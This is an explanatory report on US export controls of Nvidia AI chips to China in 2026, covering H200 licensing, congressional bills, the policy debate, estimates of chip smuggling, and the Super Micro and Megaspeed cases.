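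Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on July 14 that there had been "very few" shipments and called the quantity "trivial". *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) describes these shipments as the first deliveries and puts the number of approved Chinese buyers at around 10. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that the group of licensed buyers was growing while deliveries remained negligible, and that both governments were watching closely.

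In August China began granting import licenses case by case, and ByteDance and Tencent received H200s. The permits came with a severe limit. James reports that US licenses allowed each company up to about 100,000 chips, but that most of them had to stay outside the mainland. (The committee's figure for Tencent is higher, perhaps because it includes subsidiaries.)

Together, the two governments' conditions left Hong Kong as almost the only place most of these chips could go. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so an H200 can go there under the case-by-case policy, but not to a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia. China runs Hong Kong as a separate customs territory, so chips held there have not entered the mainland.

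Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run the H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. In Nvidia's standard eight-chip servers, 100,000 H200s can draw about 128 megawatts, excluding cooling. At that rate, all the chips that BIS approved would need more than a gigawatt, roughly a tenth of the city's peak electricity demand.

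Kessler's description of sales as "trivial" was fair in July but no longer fit by the end of October, because sales grew quickly. In late August Nvidia was still forecasting no data center revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). But in the quarter that ended on October 25, it sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200 (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

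If the chips were all H200s and cost $25,000 to $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would have bought 80,000 to 96,000 of them, or about a tenth of the number BIS had approved. They would still have provided more total arithmetic speed than the H20s Nvidia sold in early 2025 for nearly twice as much money, assuming the H20s cost $12,000 to $15,000 each. The H20s would have had about three times the total memory bandwidth, so the H200 sales probably did more for training than for inference.

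### Nvidia stops selling

On November 17, 2026, Kress, Nvidia's acting chief executive, said that the company would stop selling the H200 in China. Huang had left the post the week before, and BIS had issued its remote access rule on November 16. Nvidia also announced a board committee on national security policy, export controls and trade risk. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

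The US government had not withdrawn its approval. BIS licenses normally last four years, so Nvidia could probably resume sales under its existing ones if it changed its mind and Beijing let the chips in. But Nvidia's forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027 assumes no revenue from data center computing products in China, according to *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing. AMD can still use its own licenses.

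Nvidia can afford to leave the Chinese market. In the year ended January 2025, China and Hong Kong accounted for $17.1 billion of its revenue, or 13 percent. The halt in H20 sales then cost it an estimated $10.5 billion in revenue over two quarters, in addition to the $4.5 billion charge. But demand elsewhere has more than made up for this. Nvidia reported total revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ended October 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, and $2.4 billion of that, or about 2 percent, came from China.

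Chinese companies still want the chips. A Reuters review identified more than $3 billion of computing projects in China designed around Nvidia's restricted processors, from wealthy coastal cities to remote western provinces (AsiaOne, *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects*, 2026). Nvidia had said export controls had effectively shut it out of the Chinese market.

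## Agreement and disagreement in Washington

Washington politicians often call AI chip controls a rare case of agreement between the parties, and in Congress that is mostly true. Republicans and Democrats both want to keep Nvidia's best chips out of China and to stop smuggling, and committees have passed bills on both issues with almost no votes against. Members of Congress disagree more sharply with the White House, and some of President Trump's most persistent critics on chips are Republican senators. They argue with the administration about older chips such as the H200, and about whether Congress should take some of the decisions away from the president.

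### What each administration kept

The first Trump administration put Huawei, China's leading chip designer, on the Entity List in 2019. A year later it extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei. The Biden administration kept those measures and used the same rule for its much broader controls of October 2022. Trump's second administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, which Biden officials had issued in their last week, but kept the chip thresholds, the HBM controls and the presumption of denial for the fastest chips. It then allowed H200 sales to China, and in November 2026 it restricted chip rental abroad.

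Each party accuses the other of weakness. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said in September 2026 that "Trump is the very first president who has negotiated away our export controls" (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). A White House spokesman replied that Democrats had stood by while Biden let critical technology flow overseas, and that Trump had imposed "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history". Biden's officials left the H20 on sale, but Trump's have allowed sales of the much faster H200. The spokesman's claim is therefore hard to accept for chip sales, though easier to defend for rental, which Biden's rules largely left alone.

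### Which votes count

Three recorded votes are good evidence of agreement because each was on a standalone chip bill. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which covers cloud rental, by 369 to 22. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 to 2 that month and the Chip Security Act by 42 to 0 in March.

Votes on the annual defense bill, to which lawmakers usually attach chip measures, are much weaker evidence of agreement on chip controls. The Senate passed its 2025 version, which included the GAIN AI Act, by 77 to 20, but few senators would have rejected a defense budget over one chip provision. In July 2026 the House passed its defense bill by only 216 to 212. Democrats voted against it because of the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*), and Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version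 for the same reason.

Members of the two parties have also worked together outside of votes. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Jensen Huang in July 2025, warning him about whom he met on a trip to China. In June 2026 Banks and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked the administration for tougher rules on contract chipmakers such as TSMC, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senators Urge Tightening of Rules on Chip Contract Manufacturers* (2026). Warren used a statutory power in July to demand enforcement records, as the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026) announced. Four months later Brian Mast, a Republican committee chairman, published the administration's licensing records.

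### The bills

The table shows where the main bills on chip sales and chipmaking equipment stood on December 9, 2026.

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Main requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Cotton (R) in the Senate; Huizenga (R) and Foster (D) in the House | A way to detect chips that someone has diverted | Tracking requirements in the new defense bill |
| GAIN AI Act | Banks (R), Warren (D) | American buyers come first | Dropped in December 2025; partly copied in the January 2026 rule |
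| AI OVERWATCH Act | Banks (R) in the Senate; Mast (R) in the House | An 18-month ban on the best chips and certification to Congress for others | In the new defense bill |
| MATCH Act | Ricketts (R), Schumer (D), Risch (R), Kim (D) | Allied limits on chipmaking equipment | In the new defense bill, softened |

The Chip Security Act would require exporters to secure advanced chips with a "chip security mechanism" that shows whether they have gone somewhere unauthorized. The text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose the method, which could be software, hardware or periodic data center audits. Cotton's version also requires exporters to tell the government if they learn of diversion or tampering.

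One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore, so a signal takes at least 25 milliseconds to make the round trip. A chip that answers a Singapore server in 10 milliseconds therefore can't be in Shanghai. A slow answer proves little, since ordinary network delay could explain it. Rehman objects to the audits because "periodic" visits need not be surprise visits, and an operator who knows the date can move chips in or out beforehand.

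Industry groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, asked congressional leaders in September to keep the bill out of the defense package. They warned against "reinforcing the perception that U.S. products and services cannot be trusted". China's internet regulator cited such proposals in its complaint about the H20, which gives the warning some support. Feasibility seems to be a smaller obstacle. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Nvidia privately told Representative Bill Foster that his bill's tracking requirements were technically doable.

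The GAIN AI Act would have required companies to offer advanced chips to American buyers first, and to certify that they had no backlog of American orders, before selling the chips to China or another country of concern. Anthropic supported the bill. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon and Microsoft, which buy huge numbers of Nvidia's chips, did too. Nvidia said it never deprived American customers to serve others and that the bill would restrict competition worldwide. Congressional leaders left the act out of the final defense bill in December 2025. Banks's office says the January 2026 rule on the H200 adopted the act's core principles, according to WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026). That description is fair, though the rule gives American buyers no right of first refusal.

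The AI OVERWATCH Act has changed more on its way through Congress. Mast's version would have treated chips like weapons, giving Congress 30 days to review a sale before BIS could license it and letting Congress pass a resolution to stop it. Reuters reported that David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, endorsed a social media post that blamed the bill on "Never Trumpers" and former Democratic staff, but the committee still approved it.

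Banks introduced a Senate version on April 30 with Warren, two other Democrats and two Republicans as original cosponsors (IANS, *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now*, 2026). According to his office, the December text would require Commerce to certify to Congress that a sale of less advanced chips would not reduce American supply, break existing limits on users or help unauthorized people reach the chips remotely. Exporters now certify much of this to BIS. Banks's summary does not mention a power for Congress to block a particular license.

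The act would also forbid exports of the most advanced chips to China for at least 18 months. BIS already refuses to license them, so the ban would change little at first, but the president could no longer offer Blackwell chips in a trade deal without going back to Congress. Banks nevertheless presents the bill as a defense of Trump's policy, and his office has even adopted the phrase "super intelligence" and dropped "AI" from the bill's name.

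The MATCH Act would have the Commerce and State Departments press allied governments to stop sales of certain chipmaking equipment to China. If they refused, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies. The Dutch government objected on behalf of ASML, which makes the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under Biden, says the version now in the defense bill is weaker than the original but would still cut off several critical tools that China can buy today.

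A senior House Republican released the new defense bill on December 8. It is the main new legislation on chips since the November elections. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the House could vote within days. McGuire says the bill would also order the Commerce Department to require licenses for remote access to AI chips. The Senate and the president would still have to approve it.

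### Denying chips to preserve a lead

Senators who want to withhold chips include Republicans Banks, Cotton and Ricketts and Democrats Warren, Schumer and Kim. Outside Congress, McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, make the same case. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the most outspoken AI company on this side. Roll Call, citing Axios, described it as the notable exception to the industry's lobbying against the September bills.

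Supporters of the controls argue that chips are the input the United States can most easily withhold, because China has plenty of engineers and electricity but can't make enough good AI chips. If Chinese developers already use every chip they can get, each American chip sold to them adds to China's total. AI companies also use their models to help build the next ones, so a modest lead could grow. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a January 2025 essay that access to millions of chips would decide whether China kept pace with the United States once AI surpassed nearly all humans. A year later, at Davos, he compared the decision to let China buy Nvidia's H200 chips with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

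The military argument is simpler, since the Chinese military can use the same chips as civilian buyers. Nvidia says the Chinese military has not bought its chips. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* cites a New York Times finding that the military had been openly seeking them since 2019. Both statements can be true, because a military laboratory can buy from a reseller or rent time from a commercial cloud. Talking Points Memo also cites Nvidia modules that investigators found in Russian weapons. Those modules are small computers for robots and drones, which Nvidia says are available on resale markets, and they have little bearing on whether to sell data center chips to Alibaba.

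Opponents of denial answer that if Chinese companies can smuggle chips or rent them in Malaysia, the United States gives up the revenue without getting the lead. Huang told senators on December 3 that there was "largely no difference" between renting a chip and possessing one, and that remote access was "a feature of the last policy", not a loophole (Rogelberg, 2026, *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*). Supporters of denial can agree that renting differs little from possessing and conclude that rental needs controls too.

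The other reply is that denying China chips gives Huawei a protected market. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei and adapt its software to Huawei's chips, and it may then have no reason to switch back. On this view, the controls would extend the US lead only temporarily while helping to create a permanent competitor.

Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies and would gain if export controls left them with less compute, while Nvidia would lose customers. The two are also partners, and Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. These interests are a reason to discount each company's claims about the harm the other side's policy would do, though they don't settle who is right.

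### Selling chips to keep China dependent

Huang is the best-known advocate of selling advanced chips to China. Sacks argued for it inside the White House, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did so on television, where he spoke of getting Chinese developers "addicted". The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with funding from technology companies, argued in 2025 that the controls had helped Huawei and hurt American firms. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, urged lawmakers to leave the chip industry out of the defense bill.

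The strongest argument for allowing sales to China is about software. Developers write AI programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving a large model to another company's chips can take months of engineering. As long as Chinese developers work on Nvidia chips, their tools and habits strengthen Nvidia's position. Many of them also publish their models for anyone to download. If those models run best on Huawei chips, customers in Indonesia or Brazil have a reason to buy Huawei too. Sales would also help fund Nvidia's research and give Washington leverage, because it could threaten to cut them off.

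Jensen Huang's written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), put two principles first: the world's AI infrastructure should use American technology, and America should get the most advanced chips first and in the largest numbers. The second principle is close to the stated purpose of the GAIN AI Act, which his company, Nvidia, opposed.

Much of the dispute is about whether American chips in China replace Chinese ones or add to them. Suppose Chinese factories can make one million AI chips a year and Chinese companies want three million. If the United States sells them a million, Huawei still sells everything it makes, and China ends up with two million chips instead of one million. American sales take business from Huawei only when Chinese output gets close to demand. Advocates of selling reply that this argument wrongly treats Chinese capacity as fixed. They say investors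 decide how many factories to build based on expected demand, and will build fewer if customers can keep buying from Nvidia.

That reply depends on China letting its companies keep buying. Beijing told them to avoid the H20 and admitted only a small share of the H200s that BIS had approved, so it was protecting Huawei's market whatever Washington decided. Sacks acknowledged the difficulty in December 2025, telling Bloomberg that China was rejecting American chips because it wanted "semiconductor independence". Chinese companies do want Nvidia's chips, and bought them once their government gave permission, but they can't be relied on to stay dependent while that government restricts imports to build up a replacement.

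The revenue argument has also weakened, because China now provides so little of Nvidia's revenue that losing it would hardly affect the company's research budget. The leverage argument is harder to judge. The United States cut off H20 sales but soon agreed to restore them, while China was using its control of rare-earth magnets to press for concessions.

Few participants fully hold either position. In 2025, Sacks argued for letting Nvidia compete with a less capable chip. According to the Wall Street Journal, Lutnick was among the advisers who objected when Trump considered offering Blackwell chips to Xi Jinping that October. In practice, they disagree over how far chips exported to China should lag behind the best American chip. In January 2026, the administration narrowed the required gap considerably by allowing exports of the H200.

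### Trade talks and political pressure

Before 2025, American officials generally told Beijing that chip controls were a security matter and not negotiable. The second Trump administration has been more willing to bargain. It linked the H20 to the magnet deal, and in November 2025 it suspended its rule on subsidiaries of listed companies as part of a truce in which China paused new limits on rare-earth exports. Schumer's charge that Trump negotiated controls away therefore has some basis, although Trump did not give up Blackwell.

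Senate Democrats used Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026 to demand votes on the chip bills. Warren said Congress should set the policy by law so that "tech billionaires like Nvidia's Jensen Huang" could not negotiate it away. Republicans had already agreed to put the bills in the Senate's defense package, which was delayed until after the midterm elections. China's government had denounced the measures in July, as Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

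Companies spent money on the midterms as well as on lobbying. Anthropic gave $20 million in February to Public First Action, a political group that favors AI regulation and chip export controls. It is hard to say whether chip policy influenced many votes, but the election result will probably affect the bills. Kevin Cramer, a Republican on the Banking Committee, spoke in late November of "Chairman Elizabeth Warren", which suggests he expected Democrats to take over the committee in January. He said Warren and several Republicans would keep pursuing Nvidia even if Republican interest faded under pressure from Trump.

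By then a scandal had won the bills more support than years of argument about compute. Huang stepped down in November after the disclosure of his relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. US officials accuse her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Talking Points Memo reported that a bill to tighten controls might pass with a veto-proof majority of two-thirds in both chambers.

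### The December 3 hearing

Huang had returned as chief executive by December 3, when he was the only witness at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on export controls. Exactly a year earlier, while Congress was deciding what to do with the GAIN AI Act, he had met the committee's Republicans in private. This time they were openly hostile. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, said that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Warren tried to shift attention from the affair to the policy, asking why "our government let him do that", meaning profit at the expense of national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

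Huang conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said he believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them, and that he had given Alice Huang no confidential information. Although he had spent two years discussing China policy with the president, he also wrote that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, NVIDIA's place in geopolitics". Banks said this contradicted everything Huang had told senators in private.

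The hearing also revealed differences between Republican senators and the White House. Huang disclosed that Trump had called him twice during Huang's absence from the company, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). Ricketts wanted to subpoena the board. The committee authorized a subpoena for Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on December 17. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had asked that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent testify alongside Lutnick after reports that the two men disagreed about chip exports (China Money Network, *China Chip Controls Put Nvidia Leadership and U.S. Policy Under Congressional Scrutiny*, 2026).

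Scott backed the chip bills for the first time on the day of the hearing, according to Politico, as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His support mattered because his committee oversees export controls. The measures were in the House text five days later.

### What the public thinks

The Ronald Reagan Institute published its annual defense survey on the same day. It found that 64 percent of Americans wanted semiconductor trade policy to prioritize keeping China from gaining a military advantage in AI, while 24 percent preferred to let American firms sell their technology abroad. The wording probably increased support for the first option, since few people would choose company sales over military security. A smaller majority, 57 percent to 36, said yes when asked more directly whether the government should strictly limit sales of the most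 advanced AI chips to China.

Banks told a defense forum that weekend that more than 60 percent of Americans opposed sending China the highest-end chips. He seems to have combined the number from the first question with the subject of the second. Neither question covered older chips like the H200, which are the ones Congress and the administration disagree about.

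## Smuggling and enforcement

Most AI chip smuggling starts with a sale that looks legal. A manufacturer sells servers to a company in Malaysia or Singapore, where most buyers needed no license before November 2026, and the buyer says it will use them itself. Someone then ships them to China. The buyer may be a shell company with no data center, and a freight company may repack the servers in plain boxes. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggling by the research group Epoch AI, reports that selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so dealers there can advertise them openly.

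US prosecutors have described several versions of this route. In August 2025 they charged two Chinese nationals living in Southern California with shipping Nvidia GPUs through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia, starting in October 2022, the month BIS announced the controls. *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on tracking chips, recounts that case and a larger one from October 2026. In the second case, US authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California server business, on charges of sending China more than $300 million of servers with false end-user paperwork. The servers allegedly held RTX 4090 and 5090 gaming cards as well as A100s and H100s. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an alleged attempt to send chips through Thailand. The department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence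 Technology* announced that prosecutors in Florida had charged four people with conspiring to export Nvidia GPUs using a front company named Janford Realtor.

Investigators in the California cases reconstructed the smuggling routes from shipping and payment records months or years later. The chips themselves transmitted no information, according to *5G CATS*. Journalists have investigated sellers in China, who want customers to find them. Wu and Olcott (2025), in *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, used dozens of sales contracts, company filings and interviews to trace at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips that reached China in the three months after the H20 ban of April 2025. The most sought-after chip was the B200, which no Chinese company could legally buy.

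Trade statistics may also point to smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would explain why China's figure is higher, since an importer has little reason to hide the chips from Chinese customs but good reason to hide their destination from Malaysian officials. The gap could also have innocent causes. Countries often record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they go next, so a Malaysian-built server that travels through Hong Kong can appear in China's imports from Malaysia but not in Malaysia's exports to China.

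### What C4ADS found in public records

*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) is the most detailed recent study of the smuggling routes. It combines Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate registrations. C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks using public data, published it in September 2026.

The Chinese records showed universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were a small part of multimillion-dollar contracts with companies that lacked credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defense industry. In the trade data, Kondi found 50 shipments of restricted GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The corporate records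 concern Megaspeed, whose ultimate owners "may have ties" to China.

These quantities are small. Fifty-six chips would fill seven standard servers, and $13.4 million is about 1 percent of what Wu and Olcott traced in three months. Kondi counted only chips that the documents named, and thinks the totals almost certainly understate the problem. The study is better evidence of who buys smuggled chips than of how many are smuggled. It is especially relevant to the military argument for the controls because it links specific restricted chips to institutions with defense ties.

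### How many chips

The standard estimate in 2025, from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), was that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a 90 percent range from 20,000 to 800,000. CNAS (2025) multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year. It also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers who gave stock figures claimed an average of about 1,200 GPUs per server listing and 400 per card listing, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

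Two later estimates also cover 2025. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk projected the CNAS figure forward. Epoch AI published a new model in April 2026, which has largely replaced the CNAS estimate.

| Estimate | Period | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 | Dealers in China and their sales |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | CNAS figure, projected to 2025 |
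| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Dealers, court cases and news investigations |

An H100-equivalent is the arithmetic speed of one H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates it by dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, and Epoch AI uses the same method. A B200 therefore counts as more than two H100s, and an older A100 as about a third of one. This conversion makes the CNAS figure lower in the table than in the original count of chips. Epoch AI's total is higher than ChinaTalk's partly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from the faster Blackwell generation.

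Epoch AI estimates the same quantity in two ways and then combines the results. One method follows CNAS in counting dealers, and assumes that there were 38 to 150 in 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying the low ends gives fewer than 8,000 chips and the high ends 1.8 million, so the dealer evidence constrains the estimate very little. Epoch AI then adds chips that never pass through a dealer. The median by this method is about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

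The other method starts from cases reported in indictments and the press, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowers this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumes that about a quarter of all smuggling is detected, a figure influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent. The estimate depends heavily on this rate. If 200,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China, the total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and 2 million at 10 percent. The median estimate by this method is about 530,000.

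The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the 282,000 allegedly smuggled chips. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that the true total is above 300,000. That seems too confident, because almost 40 percent of the 282,000 are Megaspeed's, and nobody has shown publicly that any of those reached China. The case-based estimate alone also ranges as low as 180,000.

The three estimates are also not fully independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used CNAS's assumptions about dealers. Still, the evidence best supports a total in the hundreds of thousands. Even Epoch AI's low figure of 290,000 H100-equivalents exceeds the combined arithmetic speed of all the H20s that China imported before April 2025, which Epoch AI estimates at about 220,000 H100-equivalents.

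### The Super Micro prosecution

Super Micro Computer, a California company, builds servers with Nvidia's chips. On March 19, 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder who sat on its board and ran business development; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom they called a "fixer".

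The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China and directed executives at a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them through its facilities in Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics company then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. The defendants and Company-1 allegedly gave Super Micro false documents naming Company-1 as the end user, so that Super Micro's compliance staff would approve the orders.

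Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The indictment alleges that at least $510 million of these were diverted between late April and mid-May 2025, but gives no specific figure for the rest. News reports often give the full $2.5 billion as the value of the smuggled goods. At the average price in Epoch AI's figures, $510 million would be roughly 16,000 chips. The indictment also alleges that most of the servers went to China, because Company-1 had nowhere to store or use so many. Epoch AI therefore assumes a diverted total of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion. Some of these servers' chips may be the same ones that Wu and Olcott traced, since the periods overlap.

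To pass inspections, the defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers, which looked real but did not work. They used some when Super Micro audited Company-1 in August 2025, and prepared some of the same dummies for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker loosening serial number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them onto the dummies. BIS had put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to Company-1 long before the indictment became public.

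Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). The four counts include conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States (AsiaOne, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and left the board, and Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The court will sentence Sun in September 2027. Liaw's trial was due in November 2026, but Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, reports that it has moved to March 2027 because Super Micro received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to his defense.

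Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself, and they describe its compliance team as a target of the deception. The company said in August that its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme. It had been in trouble over export controls before (Fortune, 2026).

### Megaspeed

The case against Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company, is much less advanced. Megaspeed began as a spinoff of 7Road, a Chinese gaming business, took its current name in March 2023, and became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025.

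The main evidence that chips are missing is a gap between two counts that Bloomberg reported. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 GPUs, but Nvidia's checks of its sites had cataloged servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000. Epoch AI treats the difference of 50,000, worth about $1.7 billion, as possible diversion. Some of those chips could have been in transit, in storage or at sites that Nvidia had not visited, so in its model Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none went to China.

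BIS began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) disclosed in a joint statement on November 16. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, its chief executive according to the statement. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. It has announced no charges against Megaspeed. The company says that its business is lawful, that Huang left in August 2025 and that it has hired a US law firm to count its GPUs and review its compliance.

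Investigators are also looking at who owns Megaspeed, which could affect whether its purchases were legal even if every chip stayed in Malaysia. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restates the headquarters test, in force since November 2023. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent was headquartered in China, its purchases from that date would have needed licenses. Otherwise, Megaspeed could generally buy the chips and rent them to Chinese customers without breaking the rules. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed is suspected of selling Chinese customers such access.

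On November 23, BIS announced that it was adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, with a presumption of denial for license applications. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that diversion had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes. Five of the six are Megaspeed's parent, Swiftdata, and Megaspeed's units in Malaysia and Thailand. The sixth is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba that had a financial arrangement with one of the Malaysian units. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will take legal action to protect its reputation.

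The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List about 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to the company, and only after news of Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang had put the department under pressure. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said other departments had pushed for the listing but "Commerce had the pen". Trump defended Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as careful not to upset China, an explanation that fits the department's wider record. The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), a Reuters report, says Commerce had added nobody to the list since October 2025 and had held off listing more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks, including the AI developer DeepSeek.

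Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, also doubts that the listing works as written. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and BIS left out a footnote it often uses to extend a listing to foreign-made goods. BIS replied that its existing chip rules already cover the chips, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Few exporters are likely to test this by selling to Megaspeed, though a defendant in a later case might raise the missing footnote.

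### Inspections and penalties

BIS's $191 million budget for fiscal year 2025 covered licensing, rule-writing and enforcement. The Super Micro defendants allegedly sent China servers worth more than two and a half times that amount in about three weeks. As of early 2025, BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

BIS's main tool abroad is the end-use check, in which an officer visits a buyer to see whether the goods are there and being used properly. These checks need the host government's cooperation, which Singapore gave in the Megaspeed case. An officer who looks at boxes and serial numbers can miss a well-prepared fake. Nvidia also inspects some buyers itself. One broker's order for a Chinese appliance company was so large, at $120 million, that it triggered a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff to check that the buyer had installed the equipment properly.

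Criminal violations carry up to 20 years in prison and fines of up to $1 million each. BIS can also impose civil penalties of up to twice the value of the transaction, without proving intent, and bar a company from handling American exports. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. If a quarter of smuggling is detected, a fine of twice the value costs smugglers half the value on average, which is no more than the markup at the low end of that range. Much of the deterrence therefore has to come from the threat of prison, which works poorly on people who stay in China.

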